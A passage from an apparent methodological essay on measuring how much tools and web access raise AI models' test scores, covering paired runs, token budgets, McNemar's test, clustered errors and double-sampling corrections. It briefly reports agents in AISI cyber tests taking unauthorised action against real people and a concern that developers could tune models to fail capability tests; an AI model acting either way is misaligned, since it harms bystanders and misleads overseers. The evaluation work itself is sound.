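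Sireci and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker criterion, usually called differential boost, which requires only that the intended group gain more than everyone else. If extra time adds 12 marks for students with dyslexia and 5 for other students, the accommodation fails the original criterion but passes the weaker one. They argued that the other students' gain need not make the accommodation unfair, because the normal time limit may be too strict for everyone. In that case, it would be better to relax the limit for the whole class.

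But using differential boost as the criterion can also lead people to reject a reasonable accommodation. Most of the 37 studies that Cuff and colleagues reviewed found that extra time helped at least some students, but the pattern varied a good deal, and in some studies students without disabilities gained more than students with them. One possible reason is that extra time can make up for slow reading or writing but cannot supply missing knowledge. A student who is both slow and badly prepared may therefore gain little from an accommodation that removes a real barrier.

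A bad accommodation can also meet the criterion. The National Research Council imagines a spelling test that students retake with a dictionary. Students who are still learning English improve, while native speakers do not, perhaps because they were already close to full marks or didn't bother to look words up. The dictionary meets even the strict version of the criterion, yet the second test no longer measures spelling. A narrower gap between groups can also be misleading. In one maths study reviewed by Sireci and colleagues, simplified English narrowed the gap because fluent speakers did worse on that version, while the students it was supposed to help hardly gained.

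The National Research Council recommends checking scores against separate evidence of the same ability. For example, in research from the 1980s, students with disabilities had typically been given up to 12 hours for the SAT, a US college admissions test that normally took about three. Those with learning disabilities later earned lower college grades than their scores predicted, and the shortfall was larger for students who had received more time. Their college grades matched their high school grades, which suggests that the generous time limits had inflated their SAT scores. Comparing SAT scores with and without extra time could not have shown this without the grades.

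The same problem arises if two AI models take a chemistry test with and without a calculator, and the one that is weak at arithmetic gains 15 points from it while the other gains 2. The calculator could produce the same pattern on an arithmetic test, where it would be doing the work being tested, so the pattern doesn't establish that it merely removed a barrier. Evaluators would learn more by checking whether the scores with or without the calculator better predict how well each model diagnoses failed reactions in a real laboratory. Good evidence of this kind is scarce, and what exists in schools is often unreliable, so evaluators will usually have to rely heavily on a careful definition of the ability they want to measure.

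### Too much credit or too little

An evaluator who allows too much help may credit a model with an ability it doesn't have. A company that buys the model to diagnose new failures will be disappointed if many of its correct answers on the test came from forum posts. An evaluator who allows too little help may greatly underestimate what the model can do once users connect it to a search engine and a program that runs code. This is especially serious if a developer has relied on the low score to decide that the model needs no extra safeguards.

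METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, raised this second concern in 2024 guidelines. It wanted scores to reflect what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, since someone might steal the model and retrain it, and many ordinary users would try different instructions and tools. METR also worried that a developer could adjust a model to fail a test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

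The guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. A refusal or a crashed tool is a "spurious" failure, which the evaluator may repair or even count as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, the evaluator should try to improve its performance on practice tasks but leave any remaining failures in the real test uncorrected. METR treats an arithmetic error as a real failure if the model had to do the sum unaided, but as a tradeoff, which the evaluator may choose to fix, if the model could have written code but tried to do the sum without it.

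METR was more cautious about disallowing successes, because an evaluator who wanted a low score could call many of them spurious. Except in cases of memorisation, it recommended changing and rerunning a suspiciously easy task only if there was a clear bug or a new test with people showed that the task had become easier. This approach suits a search for dangerous abilities but would be too generous for a buyer comparing products. METR had not yet done a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations informed guesses.

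Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen would have preferred to test models separately with the tools available to each group of users. In what they called a compromise, they instead tested each model once with as many promising tools and techniques as possible, which gives an estimate for highly skilled users. Such a score is a poor guide to what a novice could do.

AISI gave a similar reason for allowing open internet access in its 2026 cyber tests. According to its *Incident Report*, it wanted to reproduce what a capable human attacker could do. After agents in some runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, AISI began requiring evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The original reason still holds because attackers still have the internet. AISI also wanted agents to download the tools they needed. A sandboxed run could provide those tools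 in advance, but its score might still be too low if attackers gain much from the rest of the web.

Which error is worse depends on what a high score would lead to. If it would lead to stronger safeguards, giving the model too little credit is usually the more dangerous mistake. If it would lead a hospital to trust the model's advice, giving it too much credit is worse, even though the hospital's decision is also about safety.

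Sometimes the decision is the same whether or not copied answers count. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model gets at least 60 out of 100 questions right. The model gets 52 right without tools and 68 with web search, including five answers copied from published solutions. Counting those five as wrong still leaves 63, so the developer should add the safeguards either way. If the developer had relied on the unassisted score, it would have wrongly decided not to add them.

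### A rule to write down before testing

Evaluators should make these choices before they see any results, because afterwards it is tempting to call an unwelcome success cheating or an unwelcome failure a bug. The International Network considers it best practice to document, review and approve the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, before preparing the model for testing. For help, the plan could include the following rule:

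1. Name the decision that the score will inform, and define the target ability clearly enough for someone else to apply the definition to a new task.
2. For each of the seven kinds of help, write down whether the model may use it and within what limits. Justify any permission by naming the people or product that will have this help in real use, or the ancillary skill that it replaces.
3. Exclude finished answers even where the model may search, unless most problems in real use will also have published answers.
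4. If it is unclear whether a kind of help belongs, run the test with and without it and report both scores. If the decision requires a single number, use the higher score when a high score would lead to more precautions, and the lower score when it would lead to more trust.
5. Keep to these choices after seeing the results. If a fault in the test forces a change, explain the change and report the scores from before and after it.

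## Setting up the paired runs

Once the evaluator has written down what help to allow, the runs are easier to arrange than an exam for people. A model that keeps no memory between runs can take the same questions twice, so the evaluator doesn't need the two groups and two exam papers that the Georgia Tech experiment used.

This works only if the model starts each attempt fresh. Some products save notes on earlier conversations, and an agent may leave files behind that it finds the next time. The evaluator should therefore switch off any memory feature and reset the working files before each attempt.

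### When a sampled correction is unnecessary

An evaluator who doubts a tool-permitted score can usually rerun the whole test without tools, and then doesn't need to estimate the gap on a sample of questions and apply it as a correction to the rest. Exam boards, by contrast, rescale coursework marks because students can't redo a year's coursework under supervision.

A sampled correction is worth considering only when a full unassisted run is impossible, too expensive or withheld. A full run becomes impossible if the developer retires the model after someone has made paired runs on only some of the questions. Grading is the most likely reason a full run would be too expensive. If an expert needs an hour to mark each answer to 500 research questions, a second run adds 500 hours of marking, while a sample of 50 adds only 50. A developer may also publish only a tool-permitted score on private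 questions, so outsiders can make paired runs only on the examples it has released.

The runs can be expensive. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked two leading models to work out the next term of a hidden logical formula from examples. At each of the two hardest levels, they ran 100 puzzles without tools but only 50 with code execution, to save money. At the hardest level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of 100 puzzles without tools and 44 of 50 with them, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved none of 100 without tools and 49 of 50 with them. With a gap that large, running the other 50 puzzles with tools would have added little.

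### The procedure

1. Use the same tasks in both conditions, with the same wording, files and answer format.
2. Keep the model version, sampling settings, harness and grading method fixed.
3. For the unassisted run, remove the tools and their descriptions from what the model reads, and change nothing else.
4. Allow the same number of attempts at each task, and the same limit on time or on tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes.
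5. Record every tool call, with its input and result, and the number of tokens the model used in each attempt.
6. Decide in advance how to count crashes, refusals and attempts that reach the limit.

*PRIOR* (2026) follows the first three steps closely. It tested models that could zoom into images and run code on 6,431 questions, then removed the tool descriptions and retested them on the same questions with the same settings and scoring.

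Keeping the tasks the same across both runs is harder when they include files. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a fault she found in one of her own experiment designs. One condition used a modified copy of a code repository and the other used the original. The tasks had the same names, but the models would have been working on different code, so she treated the planned pairing as invalid.

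The instructions also need careful wording. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that tools raised accuracy on questions that a program can answer, but also made the comparison with unassisted reasoning depend more on the prompt's wording. It recommends checking the result under several wordings and reporting how often the model called its tools and when it stopped.

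One attempt per task is rarely enough. In Jarmak's test on five coding tasks, one set-up beat another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because it scored 0.3 higher on a single task. When she then ran each set-up three times, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the two set-ups scored the same on that task. She considers three attempts in each condition a workable minimum.

The sixth step can change a score by several points. When GPT-5.6 Sol was allowed to use tools, four of its 50 attempts at the hardest puzzles ended in server errors. Its score is 96 percent if those attempts are left out and 88 percent if they count as failures.

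### Why the budgets should match

Suppose a model without tools has to answer after at most 2,000 tokens of reasoning, while the same model with tools gets eight rounds of 2,000 tokens each. If it scores higher with tools, the reason may be the tools or the extra reasoning, and the evaluator can't tell which from the two scores.

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 329 hard puzzles about finding arrangements that satisfy a set of rules. Each model tried the puzzles without tools and then with up to eight rounds of tool use in a Python sandbox that included puzzle-solving software. Claude 4.6 Sonnet gained the most, rising from 18.5 percent to 70.5 percent. But it ran without extended thinking, the long reasoning that many models write before they answer. With extended thinking, it might have scored much higher without tools, which would have made the gap smaller.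 GPT-5.5, which already scored 66.9 percent without tools, gained only 14 points.

The limit on tool use also affects scores. Pati and colleagues estimate that allowing four rounds instead of eight would lower some models' scores by up to 37 points. They calculated this by cutting off the recorded attempts after four rounds. A model told that it had only four rounds might have planned better, so the true drop is probably smaller.

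Tools can also shorten a model's reasoning. *ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 on 11,572 questions about images. The model wrote an average of 4,915 tokens of reasoning per question without tools and 3,023 with them. Its accuracy rose by about two points overall, but it got 9.7 percent of the questions right without tools and wrong with them. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), tools cut one model's reasoning by 31 percent and its maths accuracy by 4.1 points. Another model reasoned almost as much with tools as without, and its accuracy rose by 4.0 points.

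An equal limit therefore doesn't guarantee the same amount of thinking in both runs. Evaluators shouldn't force the amounts to match, because users who give a model tools will get the shorter reasoning too. They should report the tokens used next to the gap, as *TIDE-Bench* (2026) does, along with the average number of tool calls.

Even an equal token limit favours the tool-permitted run. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) points out that a short program can replace a calculation that would take a model a very long time to write out. Under any fixed limit, the model can therefore reach some solutions only with tools. This benefits users who pay by the token, but a model that fails without tools might still have reasoned its way to the answer under a higher limit.

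The best remedy is to make two runs without tools, one with the same limit as the run with tools and one with a much higher limit. If the run with the higher limit scores close to the run with tools, the tools mostly saved effort.

Pan and colleagues did something similar on 2,785 Earth science questions, letting models answer twice without tools and then combine the two attempts. Qwen3.5 scored 65.5 percent without tools and 68.4 with them, and combining two unassisted attempts closed about a third of that gap. Kimi K2.5 scored 64.9 percent without tools, 65.9 with them, and 66.1 when it combined two unassisted attempts, so a second attempt helped it at least as much as the tools did.

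### Choosing the conditions

There are several ways to run a model with and without tools, and the gap depends on which two the evaluator compares.

| Condition | What the model has | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | The question alone | Reasoning and recall |
| Tools offered but disabled | Tool descriptions, but calls return nothing useful | The effect of offering tools and of trying to use them |
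| Sandboxed run | Working tools that reach only chosen material | What the tools add without the live web |
| Open web | Working tools and live search | What the web adds, including any published answers |

Using disabled tools as the baseline can reverse the result, although it may seem the fairest choice because the model reads the same instructions in both runs. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models school maths problems padded with related but irrelevant text, and introduced the parts of tool use one at a time. The small model Qwen3-4B got 85.4 percent right with no tools, 84.8 percent when it had to write in the format used for tool calls but had no tools to call, 30.6 percent with a calculator that returned nothing useful, and 52.1 percent with a working calculator. The working calculator therefore raised the score by 21.5 points compared with the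 disabled one, but lowered it by 33.3 points compared with no tools.

The calculator raised the model's score by 21 points compared with the run where the calculator was disabled, but lowered it by 33 points compared with the run without tools. The second comparison is the right one for deciding whether to give this model a calculator. The model did much worse with the disabled calculator than with no tools, presumably because it kept relying on a calculator that didn't work. The effect varies a great deal, though. For GPT-4.1-mini on questions that require combining facts from several passages, scores in all four conditions were within about two points of each other.

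A tool that returns no information can also raise a score. When Pan and colleagues added a "plan and reflect" tool to a set of working tools, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 65.6 to 71.0 percent, even though the new tool returned only a placeholder. To call it, the model had to write down the information it had and what was still uncertain, which may have helped. On two other benchmarks, adding the same tool changed the score by less than two points.

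A run with disabled tools is therefore a poor substitute for the unassisted run, but it can help explain a gap. Koplow and colleagues wanted to know whether their models did better with tools because they could run code or because they had more chances to revise. They let two smaller models solve one step of a puzzle with code, then switched off execution for the next step. The models could still see the program that had worked and could revise their answers up to three times. They got at most 0.4 percent right, no better than guessing, so the extra chances to revise clearly weren't enough on their own.

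A sandbox is usually the better choice for the tool-permitted run if the aim is to test whether tools help a model reason, because the evaluator knows what the tools could reach. The difference between a sandboxed score and an open-web score doesn't measure cheating, since the web also contains ordinary facts that the sandbox lacks.

### Permitting a tool and using it

A model with access to a tool often doesn't use it. Jarmak built a benchmark to test a tool for coding agents, and she reports that on one task the agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool. The task had passed every check she could make without running it. She removed the task from the comparison because the two conditions were effectively the same.

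Whether to remove such a task depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A company deciding whether to give its agent the tool wants to know the effect of making it available, so it should keep every task, including those on which the agent ignores the tool. Someone who wants to know how much the tool helps when the agent uses it can leave out tasks like Jarmak's. They have to fix the rule for leaving tasks out before anyone sees the scores, as Jarmak recommends, and preferably apply it to a trial run.

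Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without tools and 72 right when it may search. According to the transcripts, it searched on 40 questions. It gets 10 of those right without tools and 22 right with search allowed. On the other 60 questions, it gets 50 right both times. Permission to search raised the score by 12 points on the whole test and by 30 points on the questions where the model searched.

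The tool-permitted run alone would make search look harmful, because the model searched on the questions it found hard. It got 55 percent right where it searched and 83 percent where it didn't. The unassisted run is therefore needed even when the transcripts are complete.

The calculation assumes that permission to search had no effect on the 60 questions where the model didn't search. That may be wrong. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They then repeated the questions while offering a related tool that couldn't answer them, such as one for looking up astronomical data. Accuracy fell from 98.2 percent to 63.5 percent.

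Pointless tool calls don't explain most of the lost answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4 percent to 23.4 percent, although it called the tool on only 7.8 percent of questions. It correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but when it was offered a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Adding a one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised its score to 64.4 percent.

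Two of the six models were hardly affected, and all six date from 2025 or earlier, so the problem may be smaller in newer models. But it may have made Jarmak's two conditions differ slightly, even on a task where the agent never used the tool. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the two runs on only the questions where the model didn't call the tool. If the scores differ by more than they normally do between repeated runs, offering the tool has itself affected them.

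### A comparison of two image-reasoning agents

In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked how many of the problems that agents solve with tools would go unsolved without them. They studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge an image or do a calculation. They tested the agents on 15 benchmarks covering photographs, text in images, charts and maths.

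The researchers ran each agent first with its tools, then with instructions that forbade code and told it to reason in text. They also trained a separate model without tools. They started from a model of the same family and used data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's training data, but had another model rewrite the tool-use examples as plain reasoning.

Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2 percent were also solved in at least one of the two tool-free conditions. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0 percent. Average scores changed little when tools were forbidden, and they rose on several benchmarks.

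These percentages overstate how well each condition without tools did alone, because a problem counts if either the restricted agent or the separately trained model solved it. The results for individual benchmarks imply that, with tools forbidden, DeepEyesV2 solved about 85 percent of the problems it had solved with them, and Thyme solved about 91 percent. Even two identical runs would disagree on some problems, so tools don't account for all of the remaining 15 and 9 percent.

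Thyme's figure has little to do with tools, because the model called them on only about 3 percent of questions. It solved roughly 1,500 problems with tools allowed that it missed with tools forbidden, but it called a tool on fewer than 40 of them. It must have solved nearly all the others because of variation between runs or the change in instructions.

DeepEyesV2 called its tools on almost every question, so its results are more informative. On 9.3 percent of these questions, it was wrong when tools were forbidden and right when they were allowed. The reverse happened on 9.4 percent. Many of its calls did nothing useful. When asked what a glove in a photograph was made of, one agent wrote code that only displayed the photograph again.

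A tool can contribute to an answer that the model would have reached without it, and reading the transcript is not enough to tell when this has happened. Guo and colleagues had another model pick out the attempts in which a tool supplied new, correct information that the agent then used. With tools forbidden, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7 percent of these problems.

#### Keeping only the call or only the result

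The researchers also tried to find out which part of a tool call affected the answer. They edited transcripts of finished attempts, then had the agent write its final answer. In one version, they kept the agent's call, including its code, and replaced the result with an empty placeholder. In the other, they deleted the call and left the result in place.

Removing the tool call lowered DeepEyesV2's score more than removing the result did. On ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, it scored 88.1 percent with the full transcript, 87.1 with only the call and 80.2 with only the result. Guo and colleagues conclude that such agents learn the pattern of calling tools more reliably than they learn to benefit from them. Another possible explanation is that the code in a call already contains the numbers the agent has read off the chart and the steps it plans to take, so deleting the call also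 deletes some of its reasoning.

For Thyme, keeping only the result preserved the original pattern of right and wrong answers slightly better than keeping only the call. This is weak evidence because Thyme rarely used its tools. It called them on under 1 percent of the maths questions, yet about 10 percent of its maths answers changed between right and wrong in each edited version, so the edits can't have caused most of those changes.

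#### Forbidding tools to a model trained with them

Guo and colleagues warn that forbidding tools puts an agent in conditions it wasn't trained for. It may then do worse than if it had learned to work without tools, which would make the tools look more useful than they are. Their main conclusion still holds, because they found little benefit from tools even with a baseline that may have been too low.

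The objection matters more on the benchmarks where scores fell. On TreeBench, which tests detailed understanding of photographs, DeepEyesV2 dropped from 41.5 percent to 33.1 percent when tools were forbidden. The model trained without tools scored 42.2 percent, so the questions evidently don't require tools, and much of the drop may come from the unfamiliar conditions. On ChartQA, DeepEyesV2 fell from 88.1 percent to 83.3 percent, but the model trained without tools scored only 83.4 percent, so the tools probably did help on that benchmark.

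The separately trained model isn't a perfect control, because it was trained on rewritten examples, and on fewer of them in the final stage. Few evaluators could afford to train one anyway, so most will need other ways to tell whether the model they are testing does badly without tools because it lacks the ability or because it was trained with them.

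## Calculating the gap and correcting a larger set of scores

Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks once with tools and once without, and each answer is either right or wrong. The evaluator can summarize the results with four counts: the number of tasks the model got right in both runs, only with tools, only without tools, and in neither run.

| | Solved without tools | Not solved without tools | Total |
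|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with tools | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Not solved with tools | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The tool-permitted score is 130 out of 200 (65 percent) and the unassisted score is 100 out of 200 (50 percent), so the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap can also be calculated from the 50 tasks on which the runs disagree. Of these, 40 were passed only in the tool-permitted run and 10 only in the unassisted run, and (40 − 10)/200 = 0.15.

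### Gains and losses

With tools, the model solved 40 tasks it had failed without them and failed 10 it had solved, but the 15-point gap shows only the net gain. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) splits a net improvement into "fixes" and "breaks" for this reason. The two can cancel almost completely, as they did for DeepEyesV2 in Guo and colleagues' tests.

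Some or all of the ten losses may be due to chance rather than harm from tools. If a model solves a task half the time under either condition, there is a one in four chance that it will solve it only in the unassisted run. The simplest check is to repeat the unassisted run and count the tasks on which the two results differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of control, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If two unassisted runs differ on 20 tasks, ten each way, chance alone could explain the ten losses.

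### The standard error of the gap

Another 200 tasks of the same kind, or another attempt at these, would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies in this way. Its calculation assigns each task a difference of +1 if the model solved the task only with tools, −1 if only without them, and 0 if the two runs agreed.

- The mean of the 200 differences is the gap, 0.15.
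- The squared difference is 1 on 50 tasks and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.25.
- The variance is the mean square minus the squared mean: 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275.
- The standard error is √(0.2275/200) = 0.034, or 3.4 points.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from 8.4 to 21.6 points.

An evaluator who had only the two scores might treat them as coming from unrelated sets of tasks. The variance of a right-or-wrong result is p(1 − p), which is 0.2275 at 65 percent and 0.25 at 50 percent. The standard error of the gap is then √((0.2275 + 0.25)/200), or 4.9 points, and the interval runs from 5.4 to 24.6 points. With this method, the evaluator would need about 420 tasks to match the precision of the paired calculation with 200.

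Pairing helps because tasks that are hard without tools tend to be hard with them too. Here, the results with and without tools have a correlation of 0.52. If they were uncorrelated, the same two scores would typically involve 65 gains and 35 losses, and the paired formula would also give 4.9 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the improvement "free" and recommends the paired calculation wherever practicable. In his example, two models' scores correlate at 0.5. He says pairing removes a third of the variance, but his formula gives a half.

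Outsiders often have no results for individual tasks, but they can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p) for one of the models alone. The rule happens to be exact for the tool-permitted score in this example. For the 329 puzzles on which GPT-5.5 gained 14 points from tools in Pati and colleagues' test, the rule gives a standard error of about 2.6 points. This estimate is rough because Wang mostly compared different models, not one model with and without tools.

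### McNemar's test

McNemar's test asks whether the gap could be due to chance alone. If tools made no difference overall, each disagreement between the runs would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. Fifty tosses give 25 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The 40 gains are 15 above that average, or 4.2 standard deviations. As a formula, with b gains and c losses:

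z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 30/√50 = 4.24

Many programs report the square of this number, 18. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 10, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 42,000 tests. The 150 tasks on which the runs agree aren't used in the calculation because they provide no evidence about which condition is better.

The test has several versions, and the choice between them matters when there are few disagreements. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven had it only afterwards and one only before. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.034, while the "exact" version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, gives 0.070, so only the first result is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

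Fagerland and colleagues calculated how the versions behave in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact version was far too cautious. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7 percent, although 5 percent was allowed, and it often missed real differences. The simple formula's false alarm rate exceeded 5 percent in 29 percent of scenarios, but was never higher than 5.37 percent. They recommend a compromise, the mid-p version, which takes the exact p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split. It gives a p-value of 0.039 for the 21 children, and its false alarm rate never exceeded 5 percent.

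They also advise against a "continuity correction" that subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c, because it is as overcautious as the exact test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) still applies it when comparing two ways of scoring one model on the same items. The correction does little harm when there are many items. With 40 gains and 10 losses, every version of the test gives a p-value below 0.0001.

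For most purposes, the confidence interval is more useful than any of these tests. If the runs disagreed on a quarter of 20,000 tasks, a gap of one point would be statistically significant, but few buyers or regulators would care about it.

### Repeated attempts

If the model attempts each task several times, the task's score is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task that the model solves in four of five attempts with tools and one of five without has a difference of 0.6. The standard error again comes from the spread of the 200 differences. Treating five attempts at each of 200 tasks as 1,000 separate tasks would be a mistake, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

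Miller separates the variance of the gap into parts. With n tasks and K attempts at each in both conditions:

variance of the gap = (T + A/K)/n

T is the variance across tasks in how much tools really help, and A is the variance from chance differences between attempts, summed over the conditions with and without tools. More attempts per task reduce only the error from A, while more tasks reduce the error from both.

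In the example, T and A add up to 0.2275, but the evaluator can't separate them with only one attempt per task. Suppose T is 0.0775 and A is 0.15. The standard error is then 3.4 points with one attempt per task and 2.3 with five. Even unlimited attempts would only lower it to 2.0, so after five attempts the evaluator would do better to add tasks.

Wang's measurements suggest that this split is plausible. In paired comparisons, chance variation between attempts was typically larger than variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50 percent would have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over attempts as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging may help less when comparing scores with and without tools. A calculator can take some tasks from never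 solved to always solved and leave others unchanged. This would make T large, and repeated attempts can't reduce T.

T drops out if the evaluator cares only about these 200 tasks, as a company might if they were the exact jobs it wanted done. The standard error with one attempt per task would then be √(0.15/200), or 2.7 points. Most benchmarks stand in for other tasks, so their standard errors need to include T as well.

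Miller advises against removing the chance variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. For example, the model's chance of being right might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At zero temperature, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which is as large as the total variance of a single attempt at the normal setting. The evaluator gains no precision and can no longer improve it by averaging repeated attempts. Lowering the temperature may also make the model behave differently from the one that people use.

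### Tasks that come in groups

All of these formulas assume the tasks are independent. Many benchmarks include several questions about one document or several repairs to one software project, and a tool that helps with one will probably help with the others.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 200 tasks are five questions on each of 40 documents, and that tools always change the result for all five questions or for none. The 40 gains then come from eight documents and the 10 losses from two. The evaluator effectively has 40 independent observations, so the standard error is √(0.2275/40), or 7.5 points, and the interval runs from 0.2 to 29.8 points.

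Real groups are rarely so uniform. The general method is to subtract the average gap from each task's difference, add up the results within each group, square each group's total, and add the squares. The square root of that sum, divided by the number of tasks, is the clustered standard error. It is close to the ordinary standard error if tasks within a group are unrelated, and equals 7.5 points in the extreme case.

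Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. On the reading test RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, it was only 10 percent larger. These ratios are for single scores. For the gap between scores with and without tools, pairing removes some of the effect of clustering, because a difficult passage lowers both scores, but it doesn't remove the part that arises when tools help with all the questions about a passage.

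McNemar's test needs a similar adjustment. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compared patients' answers with their relatives' on groups of questions, using a version of the test developed by Durkalski and colleagues. For each group, this version subtracts losses from gains and divides by the number of tasks to get a share. To get the statistic, it squares the sum of these shares and divides by the sum of their squares. In the extreme case, eight documents have a share of 1 and two have −1, so the statistic is 6²/10, or 3.6, instead of 18. The p-value rises to 0.058, so the gap is no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

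An evaluator with more than two test conditions, such as no tools, a sandbox and the open web, can analyse them together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a single statistical model that gives Miller's results for two conditions and extends them to any number. The evaluator also needs to allow for the number of comparisons. Four conditions produce six gaps, so the chance that at least one looks significant by accident is well above 5 percent. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does most of this arithmetic, using routines that are decades old, according to its description.

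Even a carefully calculated standard error can be too small, because it covers only what varies within the test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Messing (2026) found that the standard errors reported by typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small. If that were true of the 3.4 points here, the true standard error would be between 5.6 and 8.4 points, and at 8.4 it would be uncertain whether tools helped at all.

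### Correcting 2,000 scores from 200

Now suppose the 200 tasks are a random sample from a benchmark of 2,000. The model attempted all 2,000 with tools and scored 70 percent, but the evaluator could run it without tools only on the sample. The evaluator wants to estimate what the model would have scored without tools on the whole benchmark.

The obvious correction is to subtract the gap, which gives 70 − 15 = 55 percent. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. It is like deducting a fixed number of marks from every take-home exam.

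The four counts allow a better estimate. In the sample, the model solved 130 tasks with tools, and it also solved 90 of these, or 69 percent, without them. Of the 70 that it failed with tools, it solved 10, or 14 percent, without them. On the full benchmark, it solved 1,400 tasks with tools and failed 600. Applying the two rates gives:

1,400 × 90/130 + 600 × 10/70 = 969 + 86 = 1,055 tasks, or 52.7 percent

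This is the same as fitting a regression line that predicts the unassisted result from the tool-permitted one. The slope is the difference between the two rates, 0.69 − 0.14 = 0.55. The estimate is the sample's unassisted score plus the slope times the difference between the full benchmark's tool-permitted score and the sample's, or 50 + 0.55 × (70 − 65) = 52.7.

The two estimates differ because the sample was harder than the benchmark as a whole. With tools, the model scored 65 percent on the sample and 70 percent on the whole benchmark. Subtracting the gap assumes that the score without tools would also be five points higher on the whole benchmark. The regression estimate raises that score by only 2.7 points, because the model can solve many tasks only with tools.

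| Method | Estimate of the unassisted score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Use the 200 unassisted results alone | 50% | 3.4 points |
| Subtract the gap | 55% | 3.2 points |
| Regression | 52.7% | 2.9 points |

These standard errors are for the score on these 2,000 tasks. They are about 5 percent smaller than the usual formula gives, because the evaluator has already observed a tenth of the tasks. If the 2,000 tasks are meant to represent a wider population, the standard errors become 3.5, 3.4 and 3.1.

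Subtraction is therefore hardly better than ignoring the 2,000 tool-permitted results. It improves precision as much as about 18 more unassisted runs would, while regression improves it as much as about 66 more would. Subtraction adds the chance variation of the tool-permitted results to the estimate and removes only the variation they share with the unassisted ones. The gain is small because the correlation between the runs is 0.52, and with the spreads in this example, subtraction makes the estimate less precise if the correlation is below 0.48.

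Regression avoids this problem, at least in a large sample, because its slope falls towards zero as the correlation weakens. But it still can't give a precise estimate when the correlation is weak. Halving the standard error would require a correlation of about 0.87. Exam boards avoid regression lines in statistical moderation because they pull individual students' scores towards the average, but that doesn't matter here because only the overall score is being estimated.

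### Double sampling and prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have used this arrangement, called double sampling, for decades. They measure everyone with a cheap but unreliable method and a random sample with an expensive, accurate one. Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, applied it to employment in Norway. Official registers classified the whole population as in or out of the labour force but were often out of date. Quarterly interviews gave better answers for a sample. Swensen estimated the total with the method used above for the 1,400 and 600 tasks, and credited that method to Tenenbein's work in 1970.

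Tenenbein's formula for the variance shows how much the cheap measurement is worth. With p for the true proportion and K for the squared correlation between the two measurements, it is:

p(1 − p) × [(1 − K)/n + K/N]

Here n is 200, N is 2,000 and K is 0.52², or 0.27. So 27 percent of the variance shrinks as though the evaluator had run all 2,000 tasks without tools, and the other 73 percent shrinks as though the evaluator had run only 200. In one of Swensen's invented examples, K is 0.77, so with a very large register the variance is only 23 percent of what the interviews alone would give.

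In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI), which combines many machine predictions with a few trusted labels. A researcher might have a language model score 10,000 essays, have people mark 300 of them, and use the average difference between the human and model scores to correct the model's overall average. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the PPI formula for an average is identical to one that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976. *PPI++* (2023), a refinement that adjusts how much weight the predictions get, corresponds to the regression estimator. In the AI test, the tool-permitted result serves as the prediction and the unassisted result as the trusted label.

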